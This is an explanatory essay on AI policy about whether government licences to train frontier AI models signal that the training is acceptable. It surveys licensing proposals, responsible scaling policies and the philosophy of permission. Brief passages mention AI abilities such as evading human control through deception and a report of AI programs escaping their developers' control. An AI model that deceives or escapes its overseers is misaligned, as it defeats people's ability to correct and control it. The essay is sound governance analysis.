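# Does licensing frontier AI training signal that it is acceptable?

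## What is a licence to train frontier AI, and what could it signal?

A licence to train frontier AI is permission that a developer would need from a public authority before training one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The authority would attach safety conditions to the licence, and could refuse or withdraw it. Researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have argued for such licences since at least 2023. Some critics object that when a government licenses an activity, it signals that the activity is acceptable, whatever the conditions. Others reply that a licence marks an activity as dangerous, or that permitting an activity is different from approving of it.

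### Frontier training

Training turns a program with no abilities into a useful one. The developer buys or rents a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, starts with a model whose numbers are random, and runs huge amounts of data through it until the model can write software or pass the bar exam (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Engineers call the finished numbers the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

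In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because neither the developer nor a regulator knows beforehand exactly what a new model will be able to do, so a rule that covered only models proven dangerous would apply only after a dangerous model existed.

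To apply a licensing statute, officials need something they can measure in advance, and many proposals use computing power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that the emerging standard for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), about five times the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Computing power is a rough proxy for a model's abilities, because better algorithms or data can yield the same abilities with less computation. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for such a scheme.

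### Why regulate before anyone can use the model?

Most product regulation applies when a product reaches the market. The first reason to regulate AI models earlier is that they can be stolen before release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) contrast models with medicines in *An FDA for AI?*. There is little risk that someone will seize a drug that failed in trials and put it to other uses, but only security measures and intellectual property law protect an unreleased model from someone who wants to misuse it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates and its own disloyal employees.

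Leaks are a related worry. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. No licence condition on public release would have covered the leak, because Meta had not released the model to the public.

A model may also have effects while it is still inside the company. Developers test unfinished models on paid workers and use them internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may have large effects without ever going on sale. In 2023, the idea that a system might escape its developer's control was mostly a forecast. By September 2026, Common Dreams, a US news site, was reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged security lapses in which their own programs escaped human control.

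These are reasons to regulate training, but not yet to license it, since a government could impose security rules on developers without requiring them to ask permission.

### A licence beside its alternatives

In *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance*, Scott divides a typical licensing regime into four elements: an application process through which government chooses who may enter, a licence with terms that bind an identified holder, powers to monitor the holder, and sanctions up to revocation. Revocation is harsher than prosecution in that losing a mandatory licence puts a firm out of business, while a prosecuted firm can usually go on trading.

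A licence differs from the other instruments governments might use in what a developer may do if officials make no decision, and in who has to prove what.

| Instrument | What the developer may do by default | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Train, and pay for harm afterwards | An injured party must prove the harm and its cause, and often fault |
| Registration | Train, once it has entered its details on a register | Nobody has to prove anything about safety |
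| Reporting duties | Train, while sending the authority information such as test results | The developer must disclose, but need not persuade anyone |
| Mandatory standards | Train, within the rules | The authority must find and prove a breach |
| Licence | Not train until the authority says yes | The developer must show that it meets the conditions |
| Moratorium | Not train until a set date or until stated conditions are met | No single developer can earn an exemption by its own evidence; someone must show that the conditions for lifting it are met |
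| Ban | Not train at all | No evidence from a developer helps, short of persuading the legislature to repeal the law |

Real schemes don't always fit the table's categories. Scott notes that officials can attach conditions to a registration until it is effectively a licence, often without the procedural protections that licence applicants have. A "class licence" gives everyone in a defined group permission without an application, provided they keep to its terms. "Negative licensing" lets everyone start but allows the authority to exclude those who are unfit, as Britain once did with estate agents. Although both are called licensing, neither requires people to apply before they start. The licence at issue here is the ordinary kind, where the developer must apply and wait for approval.

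A proposal can also combine a ban, a moratorium and a licence, as one US bill does. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would also need government authorisation to develop the models the bill covers, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would put it on the government. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government could stop a model only by going to a federal judge with evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat.

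Under one proposal, chips would block unlicensed training by default, in addition to the legal penalty for it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would carry out a very large training run only with a cryptographic licence, which an authority would issue after an audit. The licence could expire after a set time, so the authority could in effect revoke it by not renewing it.

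### Permission to train and permission to release

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described licences for both deploying and developing frontier AI. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that requiring it for the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a model widely once it had shown compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. A development licence would come earlier and require adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They acknowledged that licensing at the development stage is less common, but gave two US precedents, the special certificates for experimental aircraft and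 the federal controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

Later proposals divide the process into more stages. Smith would consider a third licence for the data centre. Microsoft would hold one for the building and its chips, while OpenAI would apply for one to train there and another to release the result. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points to US nuclear regulation, in which a company needs one permission to construct a reactor and another to operate it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme, modelled on the certification of aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a computing threshold would first need a "Training Authorization". To apply, it would submit details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress, and proof that agreed security measures were in place. During training,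 the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments to test each one. The developer could deploy the finished model only after running those experiments on it.

Salvador calls this approval regulation, a term that Carpenter and Ezell define more narrowly than most. In their definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later activity and uses the resulting data to decide whether the activity may go ahead. This excludes mandatory testing without a veto, and vetoes based on something other than tests. "Approval" here means accepting evidence and does not imply admiration for the product, though a newspaper reader could understandably think it does.

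The definition fits a deployment licence better than a training licence, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. Before a run begins, a regulator can inspect the building and the security plan, look at results from earlier and smaller models, and read a forecast. If it licenses the run on that basis, it has judged the developer's precautions and predictions rather than the model. Even for finished models, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the evidence is comparable with that for medicines. Drug regulators know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and have statistical models of how often it occurs, while nobody knows whether probabilities can be assigned to the harms of frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval regulation impossible, and they expect better testing to narrow the gap. In the meantime, one developer could call itself "licensed" after a long programme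 of experiments and another after a security audit.

### Three meanings of "acceptable"

The weakest sense of "acceptable" is *legally allowed*. Every licence makes its holder's activity acceptable in this sense, but so does the absence of any law. Salvador observed in 2024 that any firm in the United States could train a model of any size, at any time and at any level of risk. In November 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) still described a federal permit as a proposal. American frontier training is therefore already acceptable in this sense, and a licence requirement would make it unacceptable for anyone who could not get a licence.

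A stronger meaning is *officially judged safe enough*. Whether a licence carries this meaning depends on what the authority examined. Belfield suggests that a developer might have to submit a structured case that a training run is "acceptably safe", as builders of nuclear power stations do. A regulator that accepted such a case would have judged the run safe enough. Many licences involve no such judgement. A television licence, for example, is in effect a tax. According to Scott, Britain's licensing of consumer credit kept out people with convictions for violent crime because of fears about how they might collect debts. Passing that check did not certify that a lender's loans were good for borrowers.

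The third meaning is *morally or socially approved*, which is to say that people think the activity is right, or at least normal and respectable. No authority can issue that approval. Scott describes the "social licence to operate", a mining term for the tacit consent of the people who live near an operation, who can withdraw it while every government permit remains valid. Governments license gambling to collect revenue and, because it sometimes attracts crime, to know where it happens, so a gambling licence is poor evidence that even the officials who issued it think well of gambling.

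In everyday speech, people shift from one meaning of a licence to the next. Scott calls an occupational licence "a form of government badge of recognition", which can help customers by showing that a practitioner meets minimum requirements, but adds that this reassurance may be misplaced where regulation is poor. The worry about frontier training is that people will take this further, moving from "the government allows this" to "the government has checked this" and then to "this is fine".

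### Who might take the hint, and from what?

At least five audiences might read something into a training licence. Members of the public might conclude that the danger is under control, or learn for the first time that there is one. Developers and their staff might find the work easier to justify to themselves, which could matter when an engineer is deciding whether to stay. Investors would see a right with a market value; Scott notes that lawyers have called such licences a "new property" because holding one can be worth a great deal and losing one can be very costly. Foreign governments might treat one country's licensing conditions as the standard of responsible conduct, or its licences as evidence that it intends to press ahead. Later legislators might treat the matter as settled, or build on the system they inherit. That system could also constrain them, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers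 to specify when a company becomes entitled to develop a model and what that entitlement covers.

These audiences can form a view of a licence without reading the statute. The text sets out the law's purposes, its conditions and the grounds on which officials may refuse a licence, but people may infer what the law means from headlines, company announcements and the fact that officials granted one. Drafters can try to control how a law is interpreted. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the US executive order of June 2026 on voluntary model sharing expressly forbids anyone to interpret it as authorising mandatory licensing. That settles how officials may use the order, but not how everyone else understands it. A licensing statute could likewise declare that a licence implies no endorsement, and a developer could still put "federally licensed" at the top of its recruitment page.

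Lawyers say a law has an expressive effect when it changes beliefs, attitudes or norms through what people take it to mean, apart from its penalties. This is easy to confuse with a licence's material effects. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a licensing scheme could concentrate the market in a few well-resourced companies. Investors could then put more money into those companies because they had fewer rivals, without anyone changing their view of whether frontier training is acceptable.

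The direction of any signal also depends on what would have happened without the licence. Scott points out that licensing can deregulate and regulate at once. When European states sold their electricity and telephone companies, for example, they retreated from public ownership but used licences to impose new rules on the buyers. Similarly, a training licence restricts developers and signals a hazard if they could previously train as they pleased, but the same licence is permissive if the legislature was close to a ban. Whether licensing signals that frontier training is acceptable therefore depends on the alternative, the audience, and the sense of "acceptable".

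## Who says that licensing would legitimise dangerous AI training, and who disagrees?

The claim that a licence would legitimise frontier AI training is a series of linked predictions about how people would react to the licence. To legitimise an activity here means to make it seem more right or more normal by having an authority regulate it. Few people have made this claim about training licences specifically. People have more often made similar claims about weak AI laws and the safety policies that AI companies began writing for themselves in 2023, and, long before that, about the regulation of pollution, war, farm animals and surveillance.

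### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People read a licence to train a frontier model as an official judgement that the training is safe enough, or right.
2. That judgement makes them less worried about the training, or less willing to oppose it.
3. Because they are less worried, dangerous training goes ahead that governments would otherwise have stopped.
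4. Letting that training go ahead is worse than losing whatever protection the licence conditions would have given.

The first three premises are empirical. Surveys and experiments could test whether people take a licence to mean that an activity is acceptable, and whether they worry less afterwards. It is much harder to test whether a dangerous activity goes ahead as a result, because nobody can know whether a legislature would have passed a ban if it had not passed a licensing law. The last premise is partly moral, because it depends on how much risk a society may accept for a benefit and whether a company may impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

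The argument also assumes that the regulator would misjudge which training is safe. If it licensed only safe training, people would be right to worry less. Airline passengers relax partly because regulators certify aircraft, and they are mostly right to. A training licence gives less ground for such confidence because it is issued before there is a model to test.

A rough calculation shows how much licensing would have to weaken opposition to do more harm than good. Suppose that without a licensing law there is a 60 per cent chance that governments stop dangerous training, and that stopping it removes the risk. Suppose also that licence conditions would halve the danger of any training that goes ahead. The law then does net harm only if it cuts the chance of a stop from 60 per cent to below 20 per cent. If the chance of a stop without the law was under 50 per cent, the law cannot do net harm,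 even if it makes a stop impossible.

The result is different for a weak licence. If its conditions reduce the danger by only a tenth, and the chance of a stop would be 20 per cent without the law, the law makes matters worse if it lowers that chance below about 11 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest against weak conditions in a country that might otherwise have banned the activity.

Some people would object to a licence even if it changed nobody's mind, because they think a state does wrong by endorsing a gamble with its citizens' lives. This objection doesn't depend on any of the empirical premises, but it does assume that permission is a kind of endorsement, which many philosophers of law would deny.

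### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first "responsible scaling policy". Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and set safeguards for each. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

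These were voluntary promises that no government had approved. They resembled a licence in one way, because they publicly set out the terms on which a company might continue. Their critics made much the same complaint that could be made about a licence.

Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed himself Gabe made the angriest version of this argument. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused safety researchers of letting companies use the policies to "safety-wash" scaling, that is, to make the race towards more capable AI look safe. They reported that when they discussed a halt with investors, politicians and business contacts, they repeatedly heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling, and that people should pursue it instead of stopping. They added that Dario Amodei,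 Anthropic's chief executive, had used the policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

Their story includes every premise of the argument, since people took a policy to mean that scaling was acceptable and so declined to support a halt. It is weak evidence, because it rests on two campaigners' accounts of their own conversations, and the people who turned them down may have had other reasons. One reader also objected to the charge of dishonesty, arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is what might pass.

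*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a 2023 critique by a writer who worked on technical standards for AI, predicted that companies would lobby lawmakers for an undemanding version of these policies. Policymakers would have trouble telling it from a strict one, because the differences were technical and nobody had quantified the risk. They would probably choose the undemanding version because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. The writer contrasted this with nuclear power, where US regulators require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. When the writer asked forecasters and safety researchers about models at the third of Anthropic's safety levels, some put the yearly chance of human extinction above 1 per cent, and as high as 5 per cent. These were guesses from an informal survey, but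 the writer thought that a company that could not rule them out was misleading people by calling its scaling "responsible".

Paul Christiano expected responsible scaling policies to have the opposite effect. He then headed the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team had helped to develop the idea. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he predicted that the policies would "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary for safe development". He also expected regulators to learn from them what companies could already do, which would make it easier to require more. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the policies made regulation harder.

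Christiano thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk more than the policies would. But he thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger, and in the discussions he had taken part in, the likely alternative to the policies was less action. He estimated that very good policies could cut the risk by a factor of ten. By the arithmetic above, a measure that effective would be worth having unless governments were more than 90 per cent likely to stop the training without it. One commenter called the tenfold figure wild, and Christiano explained that he was assuming international regulation as well as company promises.

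Both sides agreed that the name "responsible scaling policy" could mislead. Christiano accepted that a private company that imposes a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not behaving responsibly, and that the word "responsible" could give people a false sense of security. A commenter on his essay predicted that the public would hear the name as a promise that it was "maximally safe" to keep going. *Risk Management Done Wrong* recommended the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. Licensing proposals can have the same problem, as with Salvador's scheme for training authorisations, which he titled *Certified Safe*.

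The two sides disagreed about what would have happened without the policies. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one, such as rules that forced a pause in some countries and not in others. He saw no sense in fighting an improvement merely because people might mistake it for a solution. Critics answered that a measure is not an improvement if people do make that mistake. Both positions are coherent, and which is right depends on how many people make the mistake and how close they were to demanding something stricter.

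### What became of the policies

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause training. The old version required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

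The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 gives the same reason at greater length. In the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to "acceptable levels" whatever its rivals did. It now separates the steps it will take on its own from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It will explain in regular risk reports whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying a model justify the risks. This test, which Anthropic applies to itself, is looser than an absolute limit.

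Christiano's prediction partly came true. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to write and publish them. Anthropic has a reason to claim credit, but GovAI also describes the company frameworks as a foundation for those laws. The law in several places now includes the idea that a developer should plan for catastrophe before building a more capable model.

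The critics were also partly right. A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a numerical ceiling on risk, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it foresaw that keeping it might mean falling behind. Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would persuade people outside the company that the danger was real, but they did not persuade many. By its own account, its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they posed little risk. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results. A licensing authority would face the same ambiguity and would have to grant or refuse a licence anyway. If it granted one, people might well infer more confidence than the evidence supported.

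We don't yet know whether the policies made anyone less worried. Governments have been slow to act on AI safety, as we would expect if the policies had reassured people, but Anthropic attributes the delay to a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. That shift could have held back strict legislation even if the companies had published no policies.

### Campaigners for a ban

Several of the groups that want a ban propose licensing, which suggests they do not believe that licences legitimise AI training.

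ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, wants both licences and prohibitions. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold that Belfield reported as the emerging standard, and would have to present plans for reducing the risks, including a way to shut the system down. Operators of large data centres would need a compute licence and would have to check who their customers were. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

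ControlAI's regulator would also enforce outright bans on building AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, can break out of their designated environment, or improve other AI systems. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and face prosecution.

ControlAI does not say whether licensing would legitimise dangerous AI training, but some of its wording would worry people who think it would. It wants licences "to ensure AI models are safe before, during, and after development". A regulator that repeated that phrase would encourage people to read every licence as a guarantee of safety.

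The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar also combines a ban with licensing, although Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. PauseAI, which organises protests for an international pause, has proposed government approval of large training runs. These campaigners seem to see licensing as part of how a ban or pause would work in practice, because it would cover systems that come close to the banned kind.

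Others call for a ban because of the danger, without mentioning licences. Their arguments would hold even if a licence had no effect on public opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make their case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a ban on frontier development because they consider superintelligence dangerous enough to require one, but they do not want the restrictions to last forever (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*). They also argue that a treaty would need strict monitoring and enforcement against countries that refused to comply (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*). Stop AI, a group known for blockading the offices of AI companies, calls for a permanent ban because nobody can prove that a superhuman system will stay safe. A guest commentary published by RUSI,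 a British defence institute, argues that governments should prevent superintelligence outright and not rely on the industry to stop.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has collected signatures for a prohibition and commissioned a US poll. According to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, only 5 per cent of respondents supported unregulated development, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute has a cause to promote, but if its figures are roughly right, there is a lot of opposition that licensing could reduce. The last two figures overlap, so many people want both robust rules and a halt to superintelligence. The poll didn't measure how many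 of them would consider the matter settled once a licensing law had passed.

The plainest recent statement of the legitimation claim comes from critics of the technology industry who are less concerned with superintelligence. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* of "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and lets business continue as usual. They were criticising a possible federal law that would require AI companies to disclose some information while barring states from imposing anything stricter.

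Such a law could do harm through the signal it sends, but also by stopping the states from acting, even if every citizen remained alarmed. Brennan and colleagues don't extend their criticism of the law to licensing. They want AI systems tested before deployment and the worst kinds banned, so a demanding licence would be closer to their own proposals than to the law they oppose. Their objection would apply to a licence only if its conditions were so weak that almost every applicant passed.

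Dickens (2026) wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, and also supports weak rules. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, he accepts that such rules may cause regulation fatigue, but finds the evidence unclear.

### Supporters of licensing

Supporters of licensing mostly defend it against the charge that it would cripple the AI industry. In a typical example, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, the author argues that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. Someone who thinks licensing would legitimise dangerous AI training could agree, and add that licensing is also how the public came to accept those industries. Whether that matters depends on whether AI licences would improve safety by a similar amount.

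The worry might apply to the article's own proposal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly to raise over $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. The author wants Congress to require a federal licence before any frontier developer can make such an offering. Otherwise, the author fears, the pension funds of millions of households will hold the shares, and those households will have a financial reason to oppose any slowdown. But if a company needed the licence to sell shares, investors could reasonably take it to mean that the government expected the business to last. The author would counter the pressure against a slowdown with legal powers, including an authority to pause training that no commercial contract could override. Those powers would protect the regulator's freedom to act but would do little to change what investors believed.

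Anthropic has moved somewhat towards the supporters of licensing. It now thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It says this could be done through national regulation. Anthropic does not ask for training licences, but a body that could reject a developer's safety case would be close to issuing them. Anthropic would also be subject to that body's decisions, which is relevant to people who worry about regulatory capture.

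Peter Salib, a law professor, comes closest to answering the legitimation argument, although he was writing about something else. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) is puzzled by writers who agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and want targeted rules, but oppose the targeted bills that come before a legislature. His complaint also applies to anyone who opposes licensing for fear of losing the chance of a ban, because they need some reason to think a ban could pass.

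### The complaint that licensing advertises danger

Other critics fear the reverse, that licensing would make AI look more dangerous or more powerful than it is. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to win rules that would hamper open-source competitors. He thought licensing would crush innovation. Some people also suspect that the warnings are publicity, since a product that might end the world must be very impressive. One reader commenting on Leahy and Gabe's essay said that some onlookers see the warnings as "marketing strategy" because the companies' leaders talk of catastrophe and then raise billions of dollars to build the thing they warn about.

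The evidence that talk of danger is good for AI companies' business is mixed. Anthropic warns prospective investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity, according to a Reuters report cited by Common Dreams. The company was nonetheless heading for one of the largest valuations in history. That suggests such warnings don't put investors off, though it doesn't show that the warnings attract them. But a writer for RUSI claims that the heads of AI companies used to acknowledge the risk of extinction openly and now prefer to obscure it in the hope of avoiding regulation, which would be odd if talk of danger helped their business.

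This complaint and the legitimation argument cannot both be true of the same people, because a licence that alarms the public does not also reassure them. But a licence could alarm voters while encouraging investors, who might see it as official proof that the technology is powerful and as a barrier to new competitors. Training could then speed up even as opposition to it grew.

### Older forms of the argument

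When a government issues tradable permits to pollute, firms that want to pollute more can buy permits from firms that pollute less. In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), the philosopher Robert Goodin compared charging polluters in this way to the medieval church's sale of pardons for sin. He worried that payment makes a wrong seem acceptable. Michael Sandel, another philosopher, argued in the *New York Times* in 1997 that a market in pollution removes the stigma that pollution deserves, because a fee treats pollution as just another business cost, whereas a fine condemns the polluter. The best reply, which the political theorist Simon Caney has developed, is that emitting carbon dioxide is wrong only when too much is emitted, and a cap on the total number of permits forbids that. This reply works less well for frontier AI. Small models are harmless, as small emissions are, but if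 a single training run could cause a catastrophe, there may be no safe number of such runs for a government to allow.

In *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994), Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand made a similar charge against the laws of war. They argued that states wrote these laws to suit military needs, so the laws prohibited little that commanders wanted to do and let armies describe the destruction they caused as lawful and even humane. Defenders of the laws reply that rules about how to fight do not permit anyone to start a war. The United Nations Charter deals with that separately, and some treaties spell out the distinction. Defenders add that wars happen anyway, and that prisoners and civilians fare better when there are rules. Supporters of AI licensing can also argue that training will happen anyway. But they cannot say that licensing regulates only how developers behave, not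 whether they may begin, because a licence is permission to begin.

Animal advocates who otherwise agree on much are divided over this argument. Gary Francione, a law professor, and Robert Garner, a political theorist, debate it in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). Francione argues that bigger cages and gentler slaughter make people more comfortable about eating animals, while the law still treats the animals as property. He wants campaigners to demand an end to animal use instead of better conditions. Garner replies that reforms spare animals some suffering now, that abolition is nowhere near, and that Francione has not shown that reforms delay it. Much of their disagreement is factual, and it resembles the one between Leahy and Christiano. But the benefits of farming reforms are easier to show than those of AI safety conditions. A hen has more room as soon as the bigger cage arrives, whereas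 if a safety condition prevents an AI catastrophe, nobody may ever know. It is therefore harder to show that the condition was worth any loss of opposition to AI training.

Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger called for a ban on facial recognition in 2018, arguing that lesser safeguards would give way as the technology spread and the public came to expect it. In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), they and Johanna Gunawan argued that the law helps to normalise surveillance when it ignores small intrusions. Brennan and colleagues recall that in 2019, as demands for bans grew, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to claiming to support it, and advertised their support. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that in their description prescribed optional audits and consultation, although many advocates had wanted to stop the police from using the technology at all.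 The best reply is that rejecting a weak law does not guarantee a stronger one, and that even a strong law may not last. Virginia all but banned facial recognition by local police in 2021, then replaced the ban a year later with a law that allows it under conditions. People also get used to the technology without legislation, for instance by unlocking their phones with it every day, so it is hard to tell how much of their acceptance comes from the law.

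## Does permitting an activity mean approving of it?

Whether a state endorses frontier training by licensing it depends on what permission is and how the law treats it, not on how the public interprets a licence. There are good arguments that one can permit an act without approving of it. But a licence is an unusual kind of permission, because an official usually has to examine the case before granting one.

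### Weak and strong permission

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority also has a rule that covers it, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it.

Von Wright needed both kinds of permission because no lawmaker can list every possible act. People keep inventing new ones, and the law has no position on them until a lawmaker considers them. Weak permission is therefore not a rule and expresses no view. American companies began training frontier models with weak permission, since no legislature had yet considered whether they should.

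A licence gives strong permission. The licensing law forbids everyone to train above some threshold, and the authority then lifts the prohibition for a named developer. Von Wright pointed out that a legal system could not forbid everything it did not permit, because it would then forbid people both to do any act its rules did not mention and to refrain from doing it. But a law can consistently forbid people to *do* whatever it has not permitted, and a licensing law applies that principle to one activity.

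Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputed von Wright's claim that permission is a separate kind of rule and more than the absence of an obligation. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) takes up the same problem. If Ross was right, a licence merely removes a developer's duty not to train, so it contains even less that could count as approval. On von Wright's account, a licence at least involves a decision to allow training, but that decision is still not a favourable opinion of it.

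Von Wright also thought that strong permission comes in degrees. The weakest is toleration, where the authority undertakes not to interfere with the act but does not stop others from doing so. Von Wright calls the permission a right if the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, and a claim if it orders them to make the act possible.

A training licence could be any of these. A licence alone would be toleration. If the same law also stopped local governments from obstructing licensed training runs, the developer would have a right against those governments. If it required electricity companies to supply the data centre, the developer would have a claim on those companies. The more protection and help the law gives the developer, the less plausibly officials can say that they are merely putting up with the training.

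### Allowing what one thinks is wrong

In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined someone who wins a lottery, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. We can think the winner acts badly and still think nobody may stop them. According to Pomona College's outline of the paper, Waldron argued that a right gives its holder permission to act but no reason to do so. The winner cannot defend the champagne by saying "I had a right to buy it", because that only answers the criticism that they had no right to.

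Waldron went further and argued that rights *must* sometimes protect wrongdoing because they are general. A right to spend one's own money, for example, covers many choices, some of which will be bad. *Defending the right to do wrong* bases such rights mainly on personal autonomy, on the ground that people can shape their own moral lives only if some of their bad choices are protected.

That justification doesn't apply well to frontier training. A company that trains a model isn't obviously shaping its own moral life, and much of the risk falls on people outside the company. The state has a stronger reason to stop someone from endangering others than to stop a lottery winner from being selfish. Waldron's argument shows that a government could consistently permit training it thought wrong, but it gives the government little reason to do so.

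Toleration is a closer fit, because governments have long tolerated things on certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a person tolerates something only if they object to it, have reasons for allowing it that outweigh the objection without removing it, and have a limit beyond which they would no longer allow it. Without the objection, the attitude is indifference or approval.

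In 1598 the French crown issued the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants live anywhere in a Catholic kingdom without having to act against their conscience. The crown's stated reason, as quoted in *Between Domination and Justice*, was to avoid leaving "any occasion of trouble and difference among our Subjects". A king could want peace with Protestants and still think their religion false. Goethe later complained that to tolerate is to insult, which would make no sense if permission implied approval.

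The history of toleration shows that a government can permit an activity conditionally while disapproving of it, but the permit itself is not evidence of disapproval. Governments license drivers without thinking that driving is wrong. To call a training licence an act of toleration, we would need other evidence that the government objected to the training, such as a preamble calling it a grave danger or a record of refused applications. Toleration also has to be voluntary. A government that wanted to stop frontier training but could not enforce a ban would be enduring the training, not tolerating it, and a licence might then be its best way of limiting the harm.

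### What the examination adds

A licensing authority doesn't leave other people alone, though the argument so far has compared it with someone who does. It examines a particular training run and has the power to refuse it. An official who signs a decision to allow that run cannot easily claim to have had no view on whether it should go ahead.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* is a 2001 account of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions. It explains that British inspectors would not license the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, because under some conditions a change in its cooling water could cause a dangerous surge in power. This implies that when the inspectors did license a reactor, they had looked for faults like this and were satisfied with what they found, so granting the license was more than toleration in von Wright's sense.

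The authority also takes on some responsibility for the training runs it licenses. If one ended in disaster, a public inquiry could ask who had read the application and why they had granted it. But being responsible for a decision is different from approving of the activity. A parole board that releases a prisoner shares the blame if it misjudged the danger, and nobody supposes that it approved of the crime. A government with no licensing system is also responsible if it could have stopped a disastrous run and chose not to, although there may be no record of that choice.

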